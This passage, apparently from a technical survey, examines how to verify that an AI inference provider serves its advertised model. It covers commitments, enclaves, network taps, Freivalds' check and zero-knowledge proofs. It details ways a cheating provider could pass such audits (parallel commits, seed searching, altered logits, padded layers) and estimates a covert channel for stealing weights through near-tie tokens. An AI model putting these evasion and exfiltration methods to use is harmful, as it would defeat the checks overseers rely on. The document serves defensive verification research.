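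The exfiltration study found that rounding leaves more than one possible choice for about 2% of tokens, and it uses two candidates for each as a working estimate. On that estimate, a 400-token answer contains about eight such tokens, so a strict verifier would have to accept 2⁸ = 256 versions. This freedom is of little use to a provider that wants to save money, because it could use M' to settle the eight near-ties, but the other 392 tokens would still have to match M's output.

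Someone stealing weights could use eight open choices to send eight bits per answer. To measure the worst case, the researchers counted how many alternatives the verifier would accept at each position. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, an undetected attacker could send less than 0.5% of the information that unrestricted text could carry, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract and as 0.01% in its list of contributions. The researchers also warn that an attacker could look for prompts with more near-ties than usual.

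### When a cheater corrects its drafts

A provider could try to pass the token check by having M' draft the answer and M correct it. Suppose M' drafts "Sydney" and a few more words. M processes the draft in one pass, and "Canberra" gets the highest total with the user's seed. The software replaces "Sydney" with "Canberra", discards the rest of the draft and has M' continue from there.

If the provider corrects every such token, the answer passes the check, as it should. Each token is the one M picks with that seed, so the user receives the answer M would have written alone, apart from rounding differences. The provider is using speculative decoding in its honest form, which *DiFR* says often makes generation two to three times faster.

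Another common version preserves M's probabilities but not its choice for each seed. Suppose M gives "Canberra" 70% and "Sydney" 30%, while M' gives them 40% and 60%.

- M' drafts "Canberra" 40% of the time, and the software always keeps it, because M likes it even more than M' does.
- M' drafts "Sydney" 60% of the time. M considers it only half as likely as M' does, so the software keeps it half the time and otherwise replaces it with "Canberra".

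The user sees "Canberra" in 40% + 30% = 70% of cases and "Sydney" in 30%, as if M had written the answer alone. But the result for a particular seed also depends on M', so the ordinary Token-DiFR score could flag an honest provider. *DiFR* proposes that the server record how it arrived at each token and that the verifier run both models, but doesn't test this. Because the provider would write these records, the seed would also have to determine when the software keeps a draft. Otherwise a cheater could label each token however it needed to pass.

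*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* points out that some faster variants keep a drafted token whenever M assigns it a high enough probability. A loose enough rule would keep "Sydney" in the answer when M gives it a probability of 25%. The user would then get a mixture of M and M', and a provider that advertises M would have to disclose the rule so that others could judge whether the mixture is acceptable.

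### Proving that the logits lead to the answer

Checking tokens this way requires M's weights, so customers can do it only for open models. A company with a secret model could check its own servers, but its customers would have to trust the result it reports.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, designed a protocol for secret models. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a hash of M at full precision, which fixes the model without revealing it.
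2. For each request, the provider picks a random seed, generates the answer and records the logits behind every token. It sends the user the answer, the number of tokens it is billing for, and a hash of the seed and logits.
3. An auditor, who has sent a prompt like any other user, receives the answer. Only then does the auditor reveal its identity and ask for a proof.
4. The provider runs the full-precision M over the same text and proves three things: that the recorded logits and seed match the hash, that they lead to the tokens in the answer, and how far they are from M's logits.
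5. The auditor rejects the answer if the distance is large at too many tokens.

The second part of the proof provides the link that Liu's protocol lacks. If a provider serves "Sydney" but commits to M's logits with the seed from the example, the rule gives "Canberra" and the proof fails. If it commits to the logits of M' instead, the rule gives "Sydney", but those logits are far from M's.

Guo and colleagues mostly measure this distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the example, M gives the three cities 69%, 25% and 6%, while M' gives them 42%, 52% and 6%, so the distance is about 0.27. When they ran Llama 3 70B honestly at 16 bits, only 0.017% of tokens had a distance above 0.1. The share was 1.7% when they ran the model at 8 bits and 11% when they replaced it with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. This supports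 the guess that a smaller model is easier to catch than a compressed copy.

They then tested how often a single answer would expose the provider. The prompts came from GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and from TriviaQA and WebQuestions, two sets of factual questions.

| Advertised model | What the provider ran | Maths | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 42% | 95% | 99% |
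| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | same model at 8 bits | 9.0% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | same model at 8 bits | 1.3% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | same model at 8 bits | 2.0% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | same model at 8 bits | 10.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

The auditor can repeat the check over thousands of requests, so the low rates for 8-bit models matter less. Guo and colleagues put the false-alarm rate below one in 100,000. They estimated it with a statistical model of extreme values rather than a direct count, because they had only a few thousand honest answers and none failed.

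Recording and hashing the logits reduced the number of tokens the servers could produce per second by 0.3% to 1.0%. Producing the proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer on a graphics card, but the provider needs it only for audited requests. In the prototype, the provider produces the proof by rerunning M inside an enclave, a protected part of an ordinary processor that its owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The auditor therefore relies on the hardware being secure, rather than on a mathematical proof.

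### Can a parallel commit still pass?

In IMMACULATE, the provider draws the seed. The proof shows that the seed matches the hash, but not that the provider chose the seed at random or before generating the answer. A provider can therefore use M' to generate "Sydney", run M over the text, search for a seed with which M's genuine logits give "Sydney", and commit to that seed and those logits. Every part of the proof is then correct, and the distance is as small as for an honest provider. As with the token check, the search is practical only for short answers, which are common for factual questions.

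For longer answers, the provider could alter M's logits slightly. With the original seed, raising M's logit for "Sydney" from 2.0 to 2.59 is enough for that token to be selected. The distance from M's real probabilities is then about 0.13, roughly half the 0.27 for the logits of M'. Wherever M already agrees with the served token, the provider can leave M's logits unchanged. This would make a substitute harder to detect than the table suggests, since every substitute in Guo and colleagues' tests committed to its own logits. How much harder is unknown, and a long answer with many altered tokens might still be detected.

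Guo and colleagues conclude in an appendix that a rational provider has no reason to use invented logits. They assume that the provider has a fixed computing budget and always runs the best approximation of M that fits the budget. If the provider could produce logits closer to M's than those of the model it serves, they argue, the computation producing them would itself be a better approximation within the budget, which contradicts the assumption.

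The argument fails when the text already exists. Running M over a finished answer takes less compute than generating the answer with M, so a provider may have enough compute for the first but not the second. Running M over the answer produces M's logits, but it requires the answer as input, so the provider still needs M' to generate it.

The threat model also excludes providers that use extra compute to serve a different model. This is reasonable if cheating takes more compute than honest service, because the provider would gain nothing. But a parallel commit can take much less compute than honest service when prompts are short and answers are long, even though it takes more than serving M' without evidence.

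A small change would prevent the provider from searching for seeds. The user would send the seed with the prompt, and the proof would have to use it. M's genuine logits would then lead to "Canberra", and the provider could get "Sydney" only by altering them, which would increase the distance the auditor sees. This would work much like the Token-DiFR check, but without showing anyone M's weights.

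In IMMACULATE, Guo and colleagues let the provider record only which 20 or so tokens had the highest logits, because storing a logit for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of space. The proof then measures how much M's logits would have to change for the same tokens to rank highest. They don't explain how the proof would check which of those tokens the software drew. Without that check, a provider could commit to M's own top 20 and use M' to choose among them.

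### Hardware that vouches for the model

An enclave can also run the model itself. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the software being loaded and signs a report containing that hash. Users can check the signature with the chip maker's public key and compare the hash with the one they expect. This process is called attestation.

Ordinary attestation covers the software present at startup, but a model's weights are usually too large to be part of it and arrive from disk later. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in enclaves, describes its solution, Modelwrap:

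1. Modelwrap splits the file of weights into blocks of 4 kilobytes and computes a Merkle root over them. For an open model, anyone can download the same weights and compute the same root.
2. Tinfoil puts the root in the startup settings of the enclave's operating system, which the processor includes in its measurement.
3. Whenever the serving software reads a block from disk, the operating system checks it against the root. If even one bit is wrong, the read fails.

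The signed report then shows that the enclave can load only weights with that root. In Tinfoil's tests, the check made loading a model about 80% slower, but it doesn't slow the model once the weights are in the graphics card's memory. If the model is secret, customers can't compute the root themselves, but they can see whether it changes.

The enclave's signed report proves what the enclave will run if someone sends it a prompt, but not that anyone does. A dishonest provider could start a genuine enclave with M, show everyone the accurate signed report, and leave the enclave idle while sending its customers' prompts to a separate, cheap server that runs M'.

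The provider can't do this if the user's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave. The enclave creates a secret key at startup, and the processor includes the matching public key in the signed report. The user's software checks the report and encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the secret key can read it. The provider can still send the encrypted prompt to the cheap server, but that server can't decrypt it for M' to answer. The answer comes back encrypted in the same session, so the provider can't replace it on the way.

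The measurement must also cover the software that handles the prompt. Otherwise a program inside the enclave could decrypt the prompt and pass it to M'. The user's software must also check the report. If the user types the prompt into an ordinary website that promises to forward it to an enclave, the encrypted connection ends at the website, and whoever runs the site can send the prompt anywhere. Tinfoil says its customers can verify the weights on each request, but its description of Modelwrap doesn't explain how Tinfoil ties their connection to the enclave.

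Once the connection is secured, a parallel commit can't work because M' never receives the prompt. But users have to trust the chip maker and trust that the chip can withstand attacks by a provider with physical access to it. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% for running models in an enclave on Nvidia's H100, and note that only certain Nvidia graphics chips support this.

### Recording what leaves the building

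*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a hypothetical treaty under which one country checks which models another runs in its data centres. Rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's chips, so Cankaya proposes a system that doesn't depend on any chip that both sides must trust.

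The proposal relies on network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. Each tap sits on the link between a group of AI servers and the outside world, and it works as follows:

1. A prompt goes in through the cable and an answer comes out. The tap hashes everything that passes, without knowing which bytes belong to which conversation.
2. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier. The provider sees the same hashes and recomputes them, to make sure that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
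3. The provider keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of what each part contains.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The provider feeds the matching traffic into a sealed set of computers inside its own building. Each side has a computer there that it trusts, and each one checks the hashes and reruns the model that the provider says it used.
6. The computers compare their results and release only a short verdict.

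If the provider can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be a false claim or a technical fault.

As in the three-colouring proof, the hashes arrive before the random choice. Unlike in Liu's protocol, the provider doesn't decide what goes into them, because a tap records the answer as it leaves. The rerun then tests whether M would have produced that answer. The seed has to be fixed in advance here too, for example by including it in the recorded traffic. If the provider could choose the seed after the challenge, it could search for one that makes M produce the recorded answer, at least for short answers.

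Companies already use network taps for other purposes. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 network devices to capture and timestamp its traffic in Frankfurt. But nobody has built the whole system that Cankaya describes, and the draft lists basic open questions, such as what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre and how to install the taps securely.

The design also assumes that the servers have no other connection to the outside. A provider with an untapped cable, or a second building that the verifier doesn't know about, could serve M' that way while the tapped servers ran M for show. Governments might address this with guards and inspections. A customer can instead use their copy of the answer. If the verifier can ask the provider to find that answer in the recorded traffic, an answer with no matching record must have come from somewhere else.

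## Can the verifier check the committed computation itself?

In a language model, the output of layer 12 is computed from the output of layer 11 and the weights of layer 12, so anyone who has all three can check that step. If a provider runs M' and commits to the values it gets, those values don't follow from M's weights, and the verifier can detect the mismatch by calculation. In principle, the verifier no longer needs a library of probes or a score like Liu's.

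Parallel commit is harder to expose this way because M's values over the finished text follow correctly from one another. The only false step is the last one, where the provider claims that M's scores led to "Sydney", so a verifier who checks the layers but not the choice of token still accepts the computation.

### Freivalds' check

Most of a model's arithmetic is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A layer multiplies a weight matrix W by a matrix X, which has one column for each token, to get a matrix Y. Each entry of Y combines a row of W with a column of X. For example, the row (3, 5) and the column (4, 2) give the entry 3·4 + 5·2 = 22.

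| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Weights W | 2, 1 | 3, 5 |
| Inputs X | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Product Y | 10, 5 | 22, 18 |

In 1977 the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published a way to check such a product without recomputing it. The arithmetic below uses remainders after division by 23, as in the Schnorr example.

1. The verifier picks two secret random numbers from 0 to 22, say 5 and 2.
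2. It multiplies the first row of W by 5 and the second by 2, and adds the rows. This gives (16, 15).
3. It combines (16, 15) with the columns of X. The first column gives 16·4 + 15·2 = 94 and the second gives 16·1 + 15·3 = 61, which leave remainders of 2 and 15.
4. It combines the rows of the provider's Y with the same secret numbers. The first column gives 5·10 + 2·22 = 94 and the second gives 5·5 + 2·18 = 61. The remainders match, so the verifier accepts.

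The totals agree because it makes no difference whether the verifier combines the rows before or after the multiplication by X.

Suppose the provider runs M', whose weights are the same except that the 5 in W is a 4. The second row of its product is 20, 15. Combining the rows gives 5·10 + 2·20 = 90 and 5·5 + 2·15 = 55, which leave remainders of 21 and 9. The verifier expected 2 and 15, so it rejects.

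A wrong product can pass by luck. Suppose the two entries in one column are off by a and b, and b is not zero. The verifier misses the error only if its secret numbers r₁ and r₂ make r₁a + r₂b leave a remainder of zero when divided by 23. For each r₁, exactly one r₂ does this, so the check misses the error for 23 of the 529 possible pairs, or one in 23. By the same reasoning, if the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p, a wrong product of matrices of any size passes with probability at most 1/p. With a prime near 2⁶⁰, that is about one in a billion billion.

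The bound assumes that the provider doesn't know the secret numbers when it commits to Y. A provider that knew they were 5 and 2 could add 2 to the 10 and subtract 5 from the 22. The first column would then still give 5·12 + 2·17 = 94, and the false product would pass. The verifier therefore has to keep its numbers secret or draw them after the provider has committed to Y.

The check saves many multiplications when the matrix is large. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, computing the product for one token takes about 67 million multiplications. The verifier combines the rows of W once and can reuse the result for every token, so each check then takes only 16,384. However, the two totals have to match exactly. Whole-number arithmetic gives the same answer on every machine, but floating-point arithmetic, which most models use, can give slightly different answers when a graphics card adds the same numbers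 in a different order.

### CommitLLM

The software company LambdaClass and the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems (CCSD) in Buenos Aires built a protocol around this check. CCSD (2026) announced it on 10 April. LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* is for models with public weights, and its developers tested it on versions that store weights and activations as 8-bit integers, so the large matrix products are exact. A session works as follows:

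1. Before any session, the verifier downloads M's weights, picks its secret numbers and combines the rows of each type of weight matrix, as in the example.
2. The provider runs M on its graphics cards as usual and returns a short receipt with the answer. The receipt commits it to the intermediate values, the prompt, the software settings, the random numbers for sampling and the token count.
3. The verifier chooses some token positions and layers.
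4. The provider opens the values there.
5. The verifier applies Freivalds' check to the large matrix products and recomputes the rounding steps between them. It then repeats the sampling rule on the final scores to see whether it gives the token the user received.

The verifier needs only an ordinary processor, and the provider doesn't have to produce a cryptographic proof for each answer.

The verifier cannot exactly check attention, the part of the model that draws on earlier tokens. The graphics card computes attention with floating-point numbers, so results vary a little between honest runs. The verifier therefore recomputes attention and accepts small differences. On texts of more than 1,000 tokens, LambdaClass found that over 99.8% of the values differed by at most one step on the 8-bit scale. The largest difference was eight steps for Qwen2.5-7B and nine for Llama-3.1-8B. Attention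 also uses stored values from every earlier token, and a routine audit checks only a sample of them.

Recording the values slows generation by 12% to 14%, not counting the time needed to finish the commitment. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the verifier needs about 1.3 milliseconds per token to check ten layers and about 10 milliseconds for a full check. CCSD lists the 70B model among those measured, but LambdaClass limits its current attention results to the two smaller models. The 70B figures therefore measure the verifier's speed, but not how closely its attention results would match an honest provider's.

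A provider that tries a parallel commit should fail at the last step. It can serve "Sydney", run M over the text and open M's genuine values, and every matrix product will be correct. But when the verifier applies the sampling rule to M's scores, it gets "Canberra". This check works only for tokens the verifier audits, and only if the provider can't choose the random numbers used in sampling. Otherwise, it can search for numbers that lead to "Sydney", at least for short answers. The receipt fixes these numbers, but LambdaClass's outline of the protocol doesn't specify who picks them.

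### Following a path back from the output

CommitLLM's verifier must process all of M's weights once to prepare its secret numbers. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the verifier gets only a Merkle root of the weights. The provider opens the few weights that each check needs, along with the committed values.

They treat the model as a network of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron holds one number, its activation. The network computes each activation by multiplying the activations in the previous layer by weights, adding the results and applying a fixed function. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, 3 and 4, with weights 2 and −1, and the function leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its activation must be 2·3 + (−1)·4 = 2. If the provider committed to 5, the verifier has found an error.

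The simplest test would pick one neuron at random from the whole network. Anchuri and colleagues found that this works badly, because two similar models often have nearly the same activations in early layers and differ only in later ones. A random neuron from an early layer would probably pass. Their protocol therefore checks a whole path:

1. The provider commits to every activation and sends the output.
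2. The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer.
3. The provider opens that neuron, all its inputs and the weights between them, and the verifier checks the sum.
4. The verifier picks one of the inputs at random and checks it in the same way, and so on back to the prompt.

On Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds. Anchuri and colleagues also ran zkLLM, an earlier system based on full cryptographic proofs, on the same machine. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to verify it, but the proof was only 183 kilobytes, compared with about 3.4 megabytes for the path.

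They claim only what they call other-model soundness, which means the protocol catches a provider that runs M' and commits to the activations of M'. For language models, they leave the case of a provider that can commit to anything as an open problem. Parallel commit belongs to that case.

Such a provider could easily pass. M's activations over the finished text contain no errors, so the provider needs to change only one number, the final score for "Sydney", to make it the highest. Llama 2 has 32,000 final scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, so a random path has a 1 in 32,000 chance of starting at the altered score. More generally, Anchuri and colleagues note that if a provider changes one value in a layer of N values, a single random path finds it with probability 1/N. If the verifier always started a path at the served token's score, it would catch this particular change. The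 provider would then have to alter a value further back.

If the verifier doesn't check how the final scores led to the token, the provider doesn't need to alter anything. The paper defines the output as a fixed function of the last layer and doesn't give a rule for sampling a multi-token answer.

The experiments are weaker evidence for path checking than they appear. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 texts. They computed an activation with M's weights twice, once from M's own previous layer and once from the other model's, and called the difference the separation value. Its average rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. The protocol's verifier can't calculate this difference because it doesn't have M's own activations. It can check only whether the committed activations follow from one another.

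Separation and the path check can give different results. Suppose a provider runs M on a slightly altered prompt. The resulting activations differ from the correct ones, so the separation is large, but each activation still follows from the previous layer. The verifier would find an error only where the path reaches the prompt. The paper's tests of forged activations also measure separation, and none of about 3.5 million paths scored below 0.37. A large separation suggests that the activations came from a different computation, but it doesn't give the probability that a path check would reject them.

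### Recomputing selected layers

In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) make the commitment smaller and choose whole layers to check. Like TOPLOC, their method starts with a polynomial that passes through the model's values. The provider then sends only a disguised form of the polynomial's value at a secret point, whereas a TOPLOC provider sends the polynomial's coefficients.

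The table of powers of 2 from the Schnorr example shows how this works. Suppose the provider commits to the line y = 9 − 2x, and the secret point is x = 3, where y is also 3. A trusted setup procedure publishes 2³, which is 8, and deletes the 3. The provider doesn't know the secret point, but it can compute 2⁹ / 8². This is 6 / 18, which leaves a remainder of 8, or 2³, and this 8 is the commitment. To open a value on the line, the provider sends the value with a short proof that it fits the commitment. Someone who knew the secret point could later switch to the line y = x, which has the same value there, so the scheme is binding only if nobody knows the secret point.

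A model's values form tables with several dimensions, such as token and layer. Baser and colleagues match this structure with polynomials in several variables, because these are faster to compute than polynomials in one variable. For 4,096 values, using two variables instead of one cut the computation time from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds.

After the provider has committed, the verifier chooses layers to audit. The provider opens some of the values in those layers and the inputs that produced them. The verifier recomputes the values from M's weights and accepts differences up to a set tolerance. Errors in some layers change the answer much more than errors in others, so Baser and colleagues concentrate the audits on those layers. A provider that knew this rule could cheat in the remaining layers, so the verifier also chooses some layers at random.

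On Llama-2-13B, the provider's extra work took 98.6 milliseconds, just under 1% of the time it took to generate the answer, and the verifier needed about 12 milliseconds. The method detected 96.02% of attacks that added noise inside the model or tampered with the prompt, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC. In a separate test of ways to save money, the method detected 99% of runs that skipped layers, 92% of runs that replaced parts of the model with simpler approximations, and 90% of runs with 4-bit weights.

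None of this settles whether M wrote the text, and Baser and colleagues note that the commitment checks "do not establish provenance". Their guarantee depends on the arithmetic audits. If δ is the chance that the verifier samples a calculation whose error exceeds the tolerance, a false record passes with probability at most 1 − δ, plus a negligible chance of breaking the commitment. When M has processed text from M', every layer's calculations are correct, so δ depends only on the step from the final scores to the token. If the audit leaves out that step, δ is zero and the bound allows a parallel commit to pass every time.

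### Proving a sample of chunks

In all three of these protocols, the verifier repeats or tests some arithmetic itself. A cryptographic proof can instead show that a long calculation is correct without the verifier repeating it, but producing the proof takes far more work than the calculation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce this work by having the provider prove only part of the model. Their protocol, Sampled Layerwise Proofs, works as follows:

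1. The provider runs the model and divides the computation into chunks, about two per layer.
2. It commits to the values at every boundary between chunks. Neighbouring chunks share a boundary, so the output of one is always the input of the next.
3. Only then does a challenge select some chunks at random.
4. For each selected chunk, the provider proves that M's weights turn the values at the start into the values at the end. It must also prove the chunk that takes in the prompt and the chunk that produces the answer, whatever the challenge selects.
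5. The verifier checks these proofs against the boundary commitments and an earlier commitment to M's weights. It doesn't need the weights themselves.

Lim and Yong tested this on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that divides into 47 chunks. They used one prompt, "The sky is", with a limit of eight tokens in total, and varied the number of randomly selected chunks.

| Random chunks | Chunks proved, with both ends | Time to commit and prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
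|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 62.5 s | 0.9 s | 75.5 KiB |
| 2 | 4 | 159.1 s | 1.5 s | 1.25 MiB |
| 5 | 7 | 276.8 s | 1.7 s | 1.77 MiB |
| 10 | 12 | 324.7 s | 3.7 s | 5.08 MiB |
| 45 | 47 | 1,256.1 s | 17.7 s | 25.98 MiB |

Proving seven of the 47 chunks (15%) took 22% of the time needed to prove all of them. The share of time was higher partly because chunks differ in size. Lim and Yong ran each setting once, with a different random selection each time, so the table gives only a rough idea of the proving time per chunk.

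Most of the work of producing a proof comes from the model's weights, so longer text adds little. When Lim and Yong doubled the maximum length from eight tokens to sixteen, proving time rose from 94.8 seconds to 99.0. The provider can therefore save time by proving several requests together. One request took 99 seconds, while twelve took 181.9 seconds, or about 15 seconds each.

They also completed one run with Llama-2-70B, again limited to eight tokens. The provider committed to the boundaries of all 163 chunks and proved five of the chunks in 1,259 seconds. Verification took 46.3 seconds and did not require the weights. But running the model took 48,706 seconds, or about 13.5 hours, because their software performs the proof system's integer arithmetic slowly at this size. Preparing the model and committing to its weights, which the provider has to do only once, took another 5.4 hours. The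 run shows that the method can handle a 70-billion-parameter model, but it is still far from usable as a service.

The provider must always prove the last chunk, which prevents the simplest parallel commit. The protocol requires the model to choose the token with the highest score. If M' wrote "Sydney" and the provider commits to M's real values, "Canberra" has the highest score, so no valid proof exists for the last chunk. In a test with GPT-2, Lim and Yong changed one token after producing the proof, and the verifier rejected it because the new token didn't have the highest score.

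A provider can still serve "Sydney" by inventing values partway through the network that lead to it. The last chunk is then correct, because "Sydney" follows from its inputs, but the invented values don't follow from the prompt. At least one chunk contains this error, and the provider passes if the challenge doesn't select it. Proving every chunk would prevent this.

### Proving every calculation

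Full proofs have become faster, though mainly for small models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every calculation behind each token of an answer, and Lim and Yong built their protocol on its code. It handles about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and about 86 for Gemma 3, a more recent model. The researchers report that this is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier work. Proving a 400-token answer would take a little over two minutes for GPT-2 and nearly five for Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute, enough to prove an answer of that length in about 13 seconds. Verification takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

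Proofs take longer for larger models. Baser and colleagues report that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-13B. According to Gailly and colleagues, zkLLM concentrates on particular parts of the computation, such as softmax, instead of proving an answer from start to finish.

A full proof covers every chunk of the computation, so the provider can't hide invented values in an unchecked one. If the proof also covers the choice of each token, and the provider can't pick the random numbers, text from M' passes only where M would have chosen the same tokens.

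Gailly and colleagues get much of their speed by proving that a finished answer is correct, instead of proving each step of generating it. The provider can therefore produce the proof after serving the answer.

### The proved model and the served model

None of these checks shows when the provider did the arithmetic. In CommitLLM, an honest provider records the values while it generates the answer, but a dishonest one could compute the same values later from the finished text. This makes little difference to a customer who only wants M's text, as long as the check confirms that M would have chosen every token.

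But this holds only if the replay uses the same model as the original run, which is difficult because cryptographic proofs work with whole numbers and providers usually run models in floating point. Lim and Yong therefore convert M into a fixed-point model, which stores each number as a whole number of small, equal steps. If the steps were sixteenths, 0.70 and 0.67 would both become 11 sixteenths, so two scores that differ in M would be tied. Real systems use much smaller steps, but the rounding errors add up over many layers.

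Lim and Yong's first conversion of TinyLlama produced nonsense. Each layer adds its result to a running total, and their software stored that total with only 12 bits. Allowing about 24 bits solved most of the problem. In a small test with 16 prompts, the converted and original models, given the same preceding text, agreed on about 90% of tokens, up from 16%.

For a larger test, they gave both versions the same Wikipedia text and compared their predictions at 334,705 positions. The two models ranked the same token highest at 84.8% or 84.9% of positions, depending on how they had calibrated the conversion. By most standards the fixed-point model was only slightly worse. It predicted the actual next word correctly 49.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the original. Two models can therefore be about equally good at predicting text and still choose different words. Gailly and colleagues report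 no significant loss of accuracy for DeepProve, but that doesn't show how often its version of a model chooses the same token as the original.

A provider could avoid the problem by serving the fixed-point model itself. The proof would then apply to the exact text the user received. But the user would get a slightly different model from the one they may have tested, and it would run much more slowly with Lim and Yong's current software. Repeated runs might also not match. When the researchers repeated the same input 20 times with the fixed-point TinyLlama on a graphics card, four of the repeats gave different tokens.

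The other option is to serve M in floating point at normal speed and prove a fixed-point replay of the answer later. Lim and Yong leave this open, and point out that a proof of the replay isn't evidence that the original run took place. If the two models disagreed as often as in the Wikipedia test, an honest 400-token answer would contain about 60 tokens that the replay wouldn't have chosen, so a strict verifier would reject it.

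A verifier that allowed this many mismatches could accept a compressed copy of the model in place of the full one. In *DiFR*'s tests, copies with 4-bit weights chose the same token as the full model 92% or 93% of the time. Those tests used other models and other text, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the proved version of M can differ from the served version more than a 4-bit copy differs from the full model. To catch such a copy, the verifier would have to distinguish the copy's mismatches from those the conversion causes, and Lim and Yong haven't tested whether that's possible.

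## What must the provider's commitment bind?

When a verifier checks an opened value, it assumes that the value belongs to the answer, model and request being audited. The standard binding property guarantees only that nobody can open one commitment to two different values. If the commitment leaves out something the verifier relies on, a provider can still cheat without breaking that property.

### One value at each position

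The four-entry Merkle tree described earlier has entry hashes L₁ to L₄, pair hashes A = H(L₁, L₂) and B = H(L₃, L₄), and the root R = H(A, B). Changing an entry while keeping R the same would take a hash collision, but the provider can also open R as a list of two entries, which doesn't need one. It claims that the first entry is L₁ and L₂ joined together. Hashing that entry gives A, and A and B give R as before. A verifier that checks the entry's format would probably reject it as gibberish, but it is safer for the committer to rule out the trick by putting a 0 in front of every entry before hashing it and a 1 in front of every pair. The fake entry's hash is then H(0, L₁, L₂), while A is H(1, L₁, L₂). Liu starts every entry with the tag "LEAF", which works as long as no pair's hash input can start the same way.

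A similar problem can arise inside a leaf. If the provider writes the nonce and the position one after the other, nonce 12 with position 3 and nonce 1 with position 23 both give 123 and therefore the same hash. Fixed-length fields prevent this.

### One session

A provider that left the prompt and answer out of its leaves could run M once, save the features and open them in every audit. If it left out only the answer, it could save a record of M answering "Canberra" to a common question and open that record whenever M' had answered the same question with "Sydney". Liu's leaves contain hashes of the prompt and the answer.

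These hashes should cover every token the model processed. Providers often add their own instructions before the user's message, and a hash of the message alone would let them change those instructions later. Some models also generate reasoning that users pay for but never see. Guo and colleagues therefore require a proof that the number of tokens on the bill matches the choices the provider recorded. They treat overbilling as a kind of substitution, because a provider that adds 600 tokens to the bill is claiming to have run a model that takes 600 more steps.

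The commitment should include the decoding settings whenever the verifier checks how the model chose its tokens. In the earlier example with a fixed seed, M picks "Canberra" at a temperature of 1, with a total of 3.09. At a temperature of 2 the noise counts double, so "Canberra" gets 3.18 and "Melbourne" gets 3.50. If the commitment left out the temperature, a provider whose substitute had answered "Melbourne" could pass by claiming afterwards that the temperature was 2. Liu's leaves don't include the temperature, but this doesn't affect Liu's scoring rule because the rule doesn't depend on the choice of token. CommitLLM's receipt includes the settings. Ideally the user sends them with the request, so that the provider can't pick convenient ones before committing either.

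The user should also choose the nonce. Otherwise a provider could reuse an old root when the same prompt and answer came up again. A fresh nonce shows that the root is new, but it doesn't show that the computation is new, because the provider can hash old features with the new nonce.

The provider's public key only labels the root. Without a signature, a provider that fails an audit can deny having sent the root, and a competitor can invent one to frame the provider. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for auditing training and inference in which the provider can sign its commitments with its private key. The signature shows who vouches for the root, but someone else may have computed the values.

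When one commitment covers several requests, it must also fix which answer belongs to which request. Lim and Yong prove up to twelve requests together by giving each its own slot in a longer text. Their verifier checks that each user's prompt and answer are in the right slot, since a valid proof alone wouldn't show whose they were. The slot can also affect the answer. In their tests, a prompt in the first slot produced the same tokens as it did alone, but prompts in later slots sometimes produced different ones because the model's position numbers and rounding had changed.

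### The weights behind the name

Liu's leaves identify the model by name, and a provider can serve any weights under that name. The commitment should contain a hash of the weights instead. Customers can check that hash for an open model, as with Modelwrap, but the provider supplies the hash for a secret model and chooses what to hash.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider can exploit this when it publishes the model's architecture, keeps the weights secret and proves each answer against a hash of the weights. The provider announces a large model but embeds a small one in the published architecture.

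A provider could pad a small model with layers that do nothing. Each layer adds its result to a running total, so a layer adds nothing if the matrices that produce its result contain only zeros. The provider could announce 80 layers, put a 20-layer model in 20 of them and set those matrices to zero in the other 60. It would run only the 20 real layers to answer users, but prove all 80 when an auditor asks for a proof. The proof would be valid because the full calculation gives the same answer. The provider could also make the layers wider and keep the real calculation in a small part of them. Neither method breaks the commitment, because the provider chooses the weights before committing to them.

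Guo and colleagues' protocol for secret models keeps both the architecture and the weights secret. The provider itself publishes the model's hash, so it could register M' under M's name. Every later proof would then correctly show that the answers came from the registered model.

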